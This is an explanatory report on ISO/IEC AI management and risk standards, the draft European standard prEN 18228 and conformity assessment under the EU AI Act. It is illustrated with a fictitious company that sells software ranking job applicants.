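# ISO and IEC standards for AI management and risk management, and conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

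## How standards, certificates and the EU AI Act fit together

A technical standard is a document that sets out a way of doing something, such as testing a cable or running an organisation, as agreed by experts. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish standards for artificial intelligence, including two voluntary ones from 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, the best known, sets out how an organisation should manage its work with AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing the risks.

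The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest product requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which are classified that way because of their use or the product they are part of. Whoever puts such a system on the EU market must first show that it meets these requirements, a step known as conformity assessment. Following a standard can make this much easier, but only if it is a European standard that the European Commission has accepted for the purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of these, so a company certified to it may still have to prove separately that its product meets the Act.

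In this fictitious example, a company with 80 employees sells software that ranks job applicants. In the EU, 150 employers use it to score about 600,000 applications a year. The software reads each applicant's CV and answers to a short questionnaire, gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a list with the highest scores first. The company trained the model on its customers' past hiring decisions, so the model may have learned old prejudices as well as useful signals. Under the Act, the company is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The employers are deployers, meaning they use the system under their own authority.

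The software is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the European standards bodies, names hiring as a key example, alongside critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The Act lets some providers of Annex III systems argue that their system poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles individuals, and scoring applicants is profiling.

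### Who writes the standards

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as DIN for Germany and ANSI for the United States. The IEC has a similar structure and covers electrical and electronic technology. The two run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose AI subcommittee, SC 42, dates from 2017. ISO lists ANSI as the subcommittee's secretariat. National bodies vote on each draft, which becomes an International Standard under ISO/IEC rules if at least 75% of those voting approve. SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 more in preparation in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

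CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, which by July 2026 had published 18 documents and was working on 35. Its remit is to serve European market and societal needs and, above all, to support EU legislation and policy. SC 42 works for national bodies from all over the world, whose laws differ. ISO also does not permit a standard to include an explicit requirement or recommendation to comply with the law, because compliance is mandatory anyway and the law takes precedence. An international standard is therefore poorly suited to setting out the requirements of one particular statute.

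The two levels are still closely connected. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, a European standard can refer to an international one, or CEN can adopt the whole international text and add the prefix "EN". JTC 21 has done this with ISO/IEC 23894, and iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2* lists the guidance among the committee's documents. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) traces the European preference for building on ISO and IEC work partly to World Trade Organization rules that stop countries from using standards to block trade. However, the European Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's requirements, and asked instead for a new European standard, which became EN 18286. The European edition of ISO/IEC 23894 is as voluntary as the original, and its "EN" prefix gives a provider no legal advantage under the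 AI Act.

### What a standard demands, and of whom

Some standards contain requirements, and others only give advice. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet, and "should" marks a recommendation (Miesner and Mattiuzzo, 2015). ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so an auditor can check clause by clause whether an organisation meets them. An organisation can also say that it uses ISO/IEC 23894, but that standard is guidance and has no requirements to audit against.

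Standards also differ in whether they apply to an organisation or a product. Pouget and his co-authors give a simple example of a product standard from food safety: a limit on lead, in parts per million, that a laboratory can check by testing a sample. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation and covers areas such as policies, responsibilities and records. If the ranking company meets it, a customer learns something about how the company works, but much less about whether the software ranks women and men fairly.

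Pouget and colleagues think the European standards for the Act are unlikely to close this gap with numerical limits for AI systems, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience with stable product types. They expect the standards to describe processes that need expert judgement at each step. If they are right, even a standard about a product will mostly govern how its maker makes decisions about it.

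### Who checks

An organisation can assess itself and declare the result, which is a first-party assessment, or an independent body can do the assessment, which makes it third-party. Certification is always third-party. ISO/IEC 17000, the standard vocabulary for the field, defines it as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons" (quoted in IAF's *What is certification?*, 2021). ISO does not issue certificates. Certification bodies issue them. Many of these bodies are commercial firms, and the organisation being audited normally pays them.

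Certification bodies can themselves be accredited, which means that a national accreditation body has examined them and formally recognised them as competent and impartial. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, each certification body decides whether to seek accreditation. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore come from a firm that no outsider has examined, so a buyer has to look for the accreditation mark. Accreditation bodies cooperate through an international association, Global ACI, which has taken over from IAF and ILAC.

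A notified body has a separate status that exists only in EU law. A member state designates it to carry out third-party conformity assessments under a given act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states that only designated bodies may do this work under the AI Act, and only for the types of AI system in their designation. Accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 does not make a firm a notified body.

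For recruitment software, the Act prescribes internal control, which means the ranking company assesses its own system with no outside body. If the company also seeks certification, outsiders will check it against the voluntary standard but not against the Act.

### What the Act asks of a provider

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the high-risk system. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, until the provider can judge the residual risk, which remains after its safeguards, to be acceptable. Under Article 10, the data sets used to train, validate and test the model must meet quality criteria, and the provider must check them for bias. Article 11 requires technical documentation showing how the system complies, and Article 12 requires automatic logging. Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers information, here instructions that explain what a score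 of 70 means and when a recruiter should not trust it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and override it. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures for making sure that its high-risk systems comply. The procedures cover design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and someone must be accountable for each. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the effort proportionate to the provider's size, with particular regard to small firms. A company of 80 people may therefore have a simpler quality management system than a multinational, but the system must still be rigorous enough to make the company's software comply.

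### How a European standard gains legal effect

The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the engineering detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. JTC 21 drafts a text, the national bodies comment on it and later vote on the revised version, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission then checks the published standard against its request and the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

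That citation creates the presumption of conformity. When a provider follows the cited standard, authorities take the legal requirements it covers as met, and according to the European Commission, the burden of proof shifts to them. The standard's Annex ZA maps its clauses to provisions of the Act, which shows what the presumption covers. The provider has to demonstrate compliance with any other requirements itself. It may also work directly from the text of the law instead of the standard, but then it doesn't get the presumption.

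This gives private associations a good deal of influence over what a law means in practice. Pouget and colleagues report critics' objections that the committees work behind closed doors and that well-resourced technology companies dominate them. The second complaint is easy to believe, since CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft the standards, and the grants available cover only part of the need. A non-governmental organisation took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a case that closed on 25 November, because the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before it approves them. She did urge the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Her finding covers only the Commission's conduct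 and leaves open whether industry has too much weight inside the committees.

### Late standards and later dates

In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, to be delivered by April 2025. Eight of the areas cover matters in Articles 9 to 15, and the other two are quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that EN 18286 was cited that month and that all the other standards were still in development. The ranking company can therefore rely on a cited standard for Article 17, but for Articles 9 to 15 it has only the text of the Act and any guidance it can find.

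The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices and lifts. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. According to its recitals, the dates were moved because standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can issue as a fallback), other guidance and the national authorities were late. The legislators thought that keeping the original timetable would have put the rules' effective application at risk and raised compliance costs more than was justified. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late again.

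A provider that lawfully sold a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Suppose the ranking company sells its present version now and plans to replace the whole ranking model in spring 2028. It could keep selling the present version unchanged, at least to private employers (systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case). The new version will have to meet the Act in full.

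### The main documents

Alongside ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. In Europe, the draft standard prEN 18228 accompanies EN 18286. It describes how a provider should manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*. The draft went out to the national bodies for comment in 2026.

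| Document | Object | Type | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | An organisation's AI management system | Requirements, open to certification | No presumption of conformity |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | An organisation's management of AI risk | Guidance | No presumption of conformity |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | An organisation's assessment of an AI system's impact on people and society | Guidance | No presumption of conformity |
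| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Requirements | No presumption of conformity |
| EN 18286:2026 | A provider's quality management system (Article 17) | Requirements, with guidance | Presumption of conformity since October 2026, as far as Annex ZA reaches |
| prEN 18228 (draft, 2026) | A provider's risk management for its AI systems (Article 9) | Requirements, with guidance | None unless CEN and CENELEC publish it and the Commission cites it |

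## Setting up an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Annex A adds 38 reference controls, which are measures that change or maintain a risk, such as policies, tests or technical safeguards. National bodies republish the standard. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is identical to the international edition.

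The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 have the same numbers, titles and core wording as those of ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). A company that already follows one of these can extend its document control, internal audits and management reviews to AI. Some requirements that seem odd for an AI standard, such as determining whether climate change is relevant to the management system, also come from the template these standards share.

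BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 has no technical differences from the 2023 version, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026). It is the British edition of the European adoption, which CEN sent to national bodies in November 2025 as a draft, *Information technology*, containing the ISO text. As with ISO/IEC 23894, the "EN" prefix brings no legal advantage under the AI Act. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the 2023 text is due for review by the end of 2028. SC 42 may already have begun work on a second edition.

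### Context, roles and scope (clause 4)

The organisation has to determine which external and internal issues affect its management of AI, such as laws, contracts and competitors. It must also consider what its AI systems are for and determine its own role towards them. CEN's draft lists AI providers, producers, customers, partners and subjects as examples of roles. These names come from ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, and do not match the terms of the AI Act. In the ISO list an "AI deployer" is a kind of AI producer, whereas under the Act the deployer is the employer who uses the ranking software. A company that works with both documents should keep a table of equivalents, or its staff may assign a duty to the wrong party.

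The organisation then identifies the people and bodies with a stake in its AI, what they require, and which of those requirements the management system will address. The ranking company would list employers, applicants and regulators, among others. Clause 4 doesn't require a written record of this analysis, but an auditor can ask a manager to explain it, which is much easier with a one-page list.

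The scope, which sets the boundaries of the management system, must exist in writing. The ranking company could draft it narrowly or widely:

> *Narrow:* The AI management system covers the development and maintenance of the CV-reading component at the company's head office.

With a wide scope, the AI management system covers the design, training, testing, sale, support and monitoring of the applicant-ranking software for all customers. It also covers the hiring data that customers supply and the cloud services the company buys.

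The CV-reading component turns a document into a table of jobs, dates and qualifications, and the ranking model turns that table into a score. The narrow scope leaves out the ranking model, so the company could run its whole management system without ever asking whether the score disadvantages women or older applicants. A narrow scope can also shift responsibility to less senior managers. Where the management system covers only part of an organisation, "top management" in the standard means the people who run that part, so the head of the CV-reading team could sign what the chief executive would otherwise have to sign.

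No clause obliges an organisation to include its riskiest system in the scope. Clause 4.3 only requires it to consider the issues and stakeholder requirements it has identified. An auditor who wants to challenge the narrow scope therefore has to argue that employers and applicants care mainly about the score, so the company ignored requirements it had itself recognised when it left out the ranking model. This is a good argument, but it works only if the company counted applicants among its stakeholders.

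### Leadership and policy (clause 5)

Top management must establish a written AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and provides a framework for setting objectives. The policy must also commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. Management must provide the resources the system needs and build its requirements into ordinary business processes. It must also assign responsibility for ensuring that the system conforms to the standard and for reporting on its performance, and in a company of 80 one person can do both.

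An auditor will ask for the AI policy and for evidence that staff have received it. They may then ask a developer what the policy means for their work, because clause 7.3 requires staff to be aware of it. Minutes recording that the chief executive postponed a release after a poor fairness test would be better evidence of commitment than a signature on the policy.

### Planning: impacts, risks and objectives (clause 6)

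Clause 6 is the core of the standard. The organisation first sets its AI risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then has to assess the impact of its AI systems on people, assess the risks and decide what to do about them. Impact assessment comes last in the text, in clause 6.1.4, but the organisation must consider its results in the risk assessment under clause 6.1.2. It therefore makes sense to do the impact assessment first, and the standard allows this because, according to its introduction, the order of the clauses does not imply an order of work.

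In the impact assessment, the organization must determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, taking into account the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved. It must document the result of each assessment.

The risk assessment covers consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies. For each risk, the organisation judges the consequences and, where applicable, the realistic likelihood, then sets a risk level. It compares these levels with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". The standard does not prescribe a method, but ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on it. An auditor could pick one risk and ask for two successive assessments of it. If the level fell from high to medium, the records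 should show what changed.

Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment. The organisation chooses how to deal with each risk, decides which controls it needs, and compares them with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any. It adds its own controls where Annex A is not enough. It then produces a statement of applicability, which lists the controls with reasons, and a risk treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risk, so an auditor will look for evidence of who accepted the risk and when.

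Clause 6.2 requires AI objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". For each objective, the organisation determines the tasks, the resources, the person responsible, the completion date and how it will evaluate the result. The ranking company could, for example, aim for a difference of less than two points between the average scores of women and men with matched CVs in a quarterly test. "Treat applicants fairly" would be harder to evaluate.

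### The controls of Annex A and the guidance of Annex B

Annex A is labelled normative, which means that it forms part of the standard's requirements. However, its opening paragraph states that an organisation need not use all the controls and can design its own. Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to compare its controls with those in Annex A. An organisation that skips this comparison fails the standard, however good its safeguards are, but one that makes it can leave out controls for sound reasons. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to implement the controls it has determined are necessary.

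Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control in Annex A. Both annexes are headed "normative", but Annex B is much less binding. An organisation can extend, modify or replace the guidance without explaining why in its statement of applicability. Where Annex B repeats the controls, it uses "should" instead of Annex A's "shall", with one stray exception.

| Area of Annex A | Controls | What they require of the organisation | An example of the advice in Annex B |
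|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Write an AI policy, check how it fits with other policies, review it | Include a process for handling exceptions to the policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Allocate roles; create a way to report concerns | Let staff report anonymously and protect them from reprisals |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools, computing resources and people behind an AI system | Record known or potential bias in the data |
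| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Set up a process, assess impacts on individuals and on society, keep the results | Consider the needs of children, older people and workers |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Set development objectives and processes; document requirements, design, testing, deployment and monitoring; provide technical documentation; decide when to log events | Define the criteria that a system must meet before release |
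| A.7 Data | 5 | Manage data and document its acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation | Compare training data with the conditions in which the system will operate |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Inform users, let outsiders report harm, plan how to communicate incidents, determine reporting obligations | Explain how and when a user should override the system |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Set processes and objectives for responsible use; keep to the intended use | Give human reviewers the authority to override decisions |
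| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities, check suppliers, consider customers' needs | Tell customers the limits within which the system is valid |

Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something. An outsider can check very little without these records, but the organisation could meet many of these controls without changing the ranking software. For example, a perfect register of training data may list a known bias that nobody corrects. Only a few controls go further. A.7.4, for instance, requires the organisation to ensure that its data meets its quality requirements, although the organisation writes those requirements itself.

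### The statement of applicability

The statement of applicability connects the risk assessment with the controls. It has to justify every inclusion as well as every exclusion. According to a note in the definition, it must also reflect all the risks that the organisation has identified and the controls that address them. A valid reason for leaving a control out is that the risk assessment does not show a need for it, or that no law or other external requirement demands it. Five lines from the ranking company's statement might look like this:

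| Control | Decision | Justification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Included | The model may give women lower scores than men with similar CVs | A test report for each release, with results by sex and age group |
| A.7.5 Data provenance | Included | The training data comes from customers with different hiring practices | A register of data sets, with source, period and later changes |
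| A.8.3 External reporting | Included | Applicants may notice errors that recruiters miss | A web form and a log of reports and replies |
| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | Excluded | Only customers use the software; the company hires its own staff without it | A yearly confirmation from the head of personnel |
| Company control 1: no automatic rejection | Included | Employers could otherwise reject everyone below a chosen score unseen | A release test confirming that the software has no such function |

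The last control is not in Annex A. The company added it because its risk assessment identified a danger that a specific technical limit addresses better than a general policy.

The exclusion of A.9.3 is sound as long as the facts behind it hold. If the company starts using the software to rank its own applicants, it needs objectives for that use. It also needs objectives if it widens the scope to include other AI tools it uses, such as a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Because the entry above includes a fact, not just the words "not applicable", an auditor can check it, for example by asking how the company filled its last three vacancies.

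### Support, operation, evaluation and improvement (clauses 7 to 10)

Clause 7 covers what the management system needs to run. The organisation provides resources, decides what competence people need for work that affects its AI, and keeps evidence that they have that competence. An auditor might ask for the training record of whoever approved the last fairness test. The organisation also plans its communication and controls its documents so that people use the right version and no change goes unnoticed. The amount of paperwork can vary with the organisation's size and complexity.

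Under clause 8 the organisation carries out what it planned. It implements the controls, checks whether they work and keeps relevant outside services under control. It repeats its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change, and it keeps all the results. An auditor can therefore usefully ask to see the latest major change to the ranking model and the assessments that went with it.

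Clause 9 requires the organisation to decide what it will measure, how and when, and to evaluate the results. It must also conduct internal audits and select auditors so that the process is objective and impartial. This can be hard in a small company, where most people who understand the ranking model will have helped to build it. The simplest solution may be to have an outside party do the internal audit on the organisation's behalf, which the definition of an audit allows. The organisation must keep records of the audit programme and the audit results.

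Top management then reviews the whole system at planned intervals. The review covers follow-up to earlier reviews, changes in circumstances and in stakeholders' expectations, measurement and audit results, and trends in nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement). The results must include decisions about improvements and any changes the system needs. An auditor can quickly see from the minutes whether the managers made these decisions.

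Clause 10 covers improvement and what to do when something goes wrong. Suppose an employer reports that the software gave several applicants over 55 surprisingly low scores. The company finds that the CV-reading component misread an older date format and dropped the applicants' early jobs. It also finds that nobody had run the test for old CVs that the company's own procedure requires. To deal with the immediate damage, it corrects the component, recalculates the scores and tells the employers concerned. The clause also requires it to look for the cause and for similar problems. The company discovers that it had skipped other tests too, blocks any release without a complete test report, and checks some months later whether the block works. It must keep evidence of the nonconformity, the actions it took and their results.

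### How a weak system shows

A management system can have all its documents and still achieve little. The first thing to check is its scope. If the ranking company's website advertises applicant scores but the scope mentions only CV reading, a customer can spot the gap without seeing internal records. The company may find the same gap in its complaints log, if most complaints are about a product that the management system does not cover.

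A company's records can show that a control exists only on paper. The company may have approved all its procedures in the same fortnight before an audit, or have a fairness-testing procedure but no test reports for its last four releases. An empty log of concerns is harder to interpret, because employees may have had no concerns or may not have known where to send them. Asking a few of them usually settles the matter. Even a control that people do carry out may fail. According to a note in the standard's definition, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", and clause 8.1 requires the organisation to monitor whether they do.

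Neglected objectives tend to show up in the management review. If the company promised a score difference of less than two points and the review minutes contain no figure for three quarters, it has probably stopped measuring. Measuring an objective is also pointless if the objective is too easy. "Publish a fairness report every year" is measurable, but the company would meet it even if the report showed that its software was getting worse.

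### What the standard leaves to the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a performance threshold for any AI system, prescribe a particular test or define an acceptable level of risk. The organisation chooses all of these. Annex B illustrates this with the F1 score, a common measure for systems that sort cases into two groups. It combines precision (here, the share of applicants put forward by the software who are suitable) with recall (the share of suitable applicants whom the software puts forward):

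F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, the F1 score is about 0.67. The ranking company may accept a score of 0.65 while a competitor requires 0.80, and both can conform to the standard. Annex B doesn't give acceptable values, but it suggests basing them on expert advice and on what people expect compared with existing practice without AI, such as recruiters reading every CV themselves.

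A single F1 score for all applicants also does not show differences between groups. The software might find 80% of suitable men but only 68% of suitable women. Annex B advises organisations to plan how they will evaluate risks to individuals and groups, but it does not name a test for such a difference or set a limit on its size. If a system does not meet the organisation's own criteria, Annex B advises the organisation to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which need not mean withdrawing the system.

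No single error rate could suit every kind of AI system, but because the standard lets each company set its own criteria, a customer cannot compare two products on conformity alone. An employer choosing between the ranking company and its competitor has to ask each for its criteria and test results.

### Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment, but the standard gives only limited detail on how to do one. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, has a fuller method. It is guidance, so an organisation can meet the clause without following it. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), sets out eleven steps. The published text, issued in Britain as BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), keeps the same headings.

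The organisation first documents its assessment procedure and how it connects to risk management and to other assessments, such as those of privacy or human rights. It then decides when to assess. The draft recommends considering a new assessment when the intended use, users, data, system performance or legal requirements change, and completing it before the change takes effect. The new ranking model planned for spring 2028 would call for a new assessment, as would a customer's wish to use the software for promotions instead of hiring.

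An organisation with many AI systems can use a short preliminary assessment to find those that need a full one. The draft gives the example of a firm that fully assesses only its "high-risk" systems, and advises such a firm to define the term in writing. The ranking company could choose its own definition for this purpose, but its software would still be high-risk under the AI Act.

The organisation next sets the boundaries of the assessment, which may cover the entire system or one component, and allocates responsibilities. The draft suggests involving people from development, sales, security and the legal department, as well as labour representatives. The organisation also sets thresholds for sensitive uses, which can seriously harm people, and for restricted uses, which are limited by laws, internal policies or contracts. Ranking job applicants is sensitive because a low score can keep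 someone from getting a job, and restricted because the Act regulates it. Scales for rating impacts are also needed so that assessors use terms such as "severe" consistently.

After this preparation, the organisation performs the assessment, analyses the results, records and reports them, obtains approval, and monitors and reviews the outcome. The record describes the system, its intended and unintended uses, the data, the algorithms and models, and where and in which languages people will use the system. It then covers who is affected, the benefits and harms, possible failures and foreseeable misuse, and the measures in response. Annexes contain a classification of harms and benefits and a template.

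One entry in the ranking company's assessment might read:

> Entry 7 concerns lower scores after a career break. It affects applicants with a gap of at least a year in their CV, who account for about 48,000 of 600,000 applications a year. Many took time off to care for children or relatives, and most of them are women. In the March test, the model scored these applicants 9 points lower on average than others with the same qualifications and experience, so some suitable people will not reach an interview. One foreseeable misuse is that a recruiter reads only the top 20 names and rejects everyone else on their scores alone. The head of product will remove the length of the gap from the model's inputs, repeat the test, and explain the problem in the instructions for recruiters. The chief executive will decide on release after the new test.

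The entry gives figures that a later test can check. It leaves the outcome open because removing one input might not help much, since the model may still infer an employment gap from the dates of an applicant's jobs.

techUK's *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, from the British technology industry's trade association, draws a clear line between the two kinds of assessment: impact assessments identify foreseeable impacts, and risk assessments set strategies for mitigation. The standards do not separate them so neatly. ISO/IEC 42001 defines impact assessment as a process for identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts, and the ISO/IEC 42005 record includes measures. The difference lies more in the point of view. Entry 7 is about what happens to applicants, while the risk assessment also considers what it would mean for the company, such as lost customers or a lawsuit. techUK concedes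 that impact assessments are hard to tie to commercial need and that profit-minded organisations often misunderstand and fear human rights questions. A company that looked only at its own risks could easily miss a harm that brings it no complaints, since an applicant rarely learns why nobody called.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment of Article 27

Some of the ranking company's customers must carry out their own assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act requires deployers that are public bodies, or private firms providing public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment when they use the high-risk systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The requirement also covers any deployer that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A city council that uses the ranking software must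 therefore do an assessment, but the ranking company, as provider, does not have to. A supermarket chain that uses the software does not have to do one either, even though its applicants may receive the same scores.

The council must complete the assessment before it first uses the software. It describes the process in which it will use the software, for how long and how often, and which groups of people this is likely to affect. It also sets out the specific risks of harm to those groups, its arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It must notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, of the results. If the council's data protection impact assessment already covers some of these points, the new assessment builds on it.

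ISO/IEC 42005 is broader in some ways than Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which concerns one deployer's use of one system. It covers benefits as well as harms and effects on society as well as on individuals, and any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it. But the organisation decides when to assess and how deeply, and under ISO/IEC 42001 it may keep the results to itself unless it considers sharing them appropriate. Article 27 sets minimum content for the assessment and requires the deployer to notify an authority of the results. A completed ISO/IEC 42005 template does not by itself satisfy Article 27, because it may lack details such as the period of use or the complaints procedure.

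The company's work can still save the council time. In similar cases, Article 27 allows a deployer to rely on an impact assessment the provider has already carried out. The council could reuse the finding about career breaks from entry 7 and add what only it knows, such as how its recruiters use the list. A loss of 9 points may end an applicant's chances if recruiters read only the top 20 of 400 names, but it may only change the reading order if they read every application.

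## Assessing risk under ISO/IEC 23894 and the draft European standard prEN 18228

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its AI risks but does not prescribe a method. ISO/IEC 23894 describes one, and the draft European standard prEN 18228, written to support Article 9 of the AI Act, describes another. The two define risk differently, so the same fault in the ranking software can look minor under ISO/IEC 23894 and unacceptable under prEN 18228.

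### Two definitions of risk

ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management for organisations of any kind. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so the definition covers an unexpectedly strong market as well as a lawsuit. An organisation's risks therefore depend on the objectives it has chosen. If the ranking company only wants to increase its sales, an unfair score matters to the extent that it reduces sales. But an unfair score is a risk in itself if the company has also made fair scoring an objective, even if no customer complains.

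CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk as Article 3 of the Act does, as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. This definition doesn't refer to the organisation's objectives, and it doesn't include positive risks. The draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". "Managing risk faced by organizations" is almost exactly how an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 23894 described its own subject. The published version of ISO/IEC 23894 refers more broadly to "risk specifically related to AI", but it keeps the ISO 31000 definition of risk.

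In prEN 18228, harm means damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can lead to one of these. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the draft's definitions, includes a note that interference does not require any loss. If someone reads your personal information without your consent, they interfere with your right to privacy even if nothing else happens and you never find out. This matters a great deal in hiring, because applicants rarely learn how software scored them. A lawsuit against the ranking company is not a harm under this definition.

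The European committee reached this position by narrowing its text. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described risks with potential impacts on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", but reported that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The May draft covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

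In its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre called for a focus on risks to individuals. It warned that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and that managing risks to those objectives is a fundamentally different task.

### A fault in the ranking software

Suppose 10,000 applicants a year mention a disability in their CVs, and 2,000 of them are qualified for the job they want. Recruiters wrongly reject 15% of these qualified applicants because the software gave them a low score. For other qualified applicants, the rate is 10%.

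Wrongly rejected at the present rate: 2,000 × 0.15 = 300

Wrongly rejected at the rate for other applicants: 2,000 × 0.10 = 200

The difference is 100 people a year, or less than one for each of the 150 employers, so no single customer is likely to notice it. Only the company can see the pattern, and it would have to look for it.

Even then, the rates are hard to measure, because employers don't find out how well the people they turned down would have performed. The company could ask experienced recruiters to reread a random sample of low-scoring applications without seeing the scores, and count how many they would have invited. Those recruiters may share some of the prejudices the model learned from, so the 15% is an estimate and may be too low.

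### Assessing the fault under ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894 is 26 pages long. It follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice about AI, so a reader needs both documents. Clause 4 covers the principles, clause 5 the framework (the arrangements that make risk management part of how the organisation works), and clause 6 the risk management process. In CEN's draft European edition, which reproduces the ISO text, the framework clause starts with leadership and commitment.

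The organisation first establishes the context by deciding what the assessment will cover, examining its internal and external circumstances, and setting criteria for judging how much a risk matters. The ranking company's assessment covers the ranking model and how employers use it. The company treats any expected loss below €25,000 a year as minor.

In risk identification, the organisation lists the things of value its AI could affect, the sources of risk, the possible events and their consequences, and its existing controls. The things of value may belong to the organisation, to individuals or to society, so the company's list could include an applicant's privacy as well as its own reputation.

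Risk analysis estimates consequences and likelihood. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to distinguish the consequences for the business from those for individuals and for society. Suppose the ranking company looks only at the business. Its lawyers estimate a 2% chance each year that rejected applicants will bring a successful claim costing €500,000:

Expected loss = 0.02 × €500,000 = €10,000 a year

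Risk evaluation compares this result with the criteria. At €10,000, the fault is minor.

The organisation then chooses a treatment. Under ISO 31000 it may avoid the risk by giving up the activity, remove its source, change its likelihood or consequences, share it with someone else, or knowingly keep it. If retraining the model costs €40,000 a year and saves at most €10,000, it cannot pay for itself. Insurance against claims is much cheaper, but it would protect the company without helping the 100 applicants.

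The organisation then monitors and reviews the risks so that it notices when its estimates go out of date. Throughout the process, it consults the people concerned and records what it has done. Consultation could change the result here, because a disability organisation would probably not describe the problem as an expected loss of €10,000.

ISO/IEC 23894 allows the company to count the 100 people, and its advice on individuals encourages this. But because this is only advice, a company can ignore it and still truthfully say that it used the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 makes this part of the assessment compulsory, although the organisation still chooses its own criteria.

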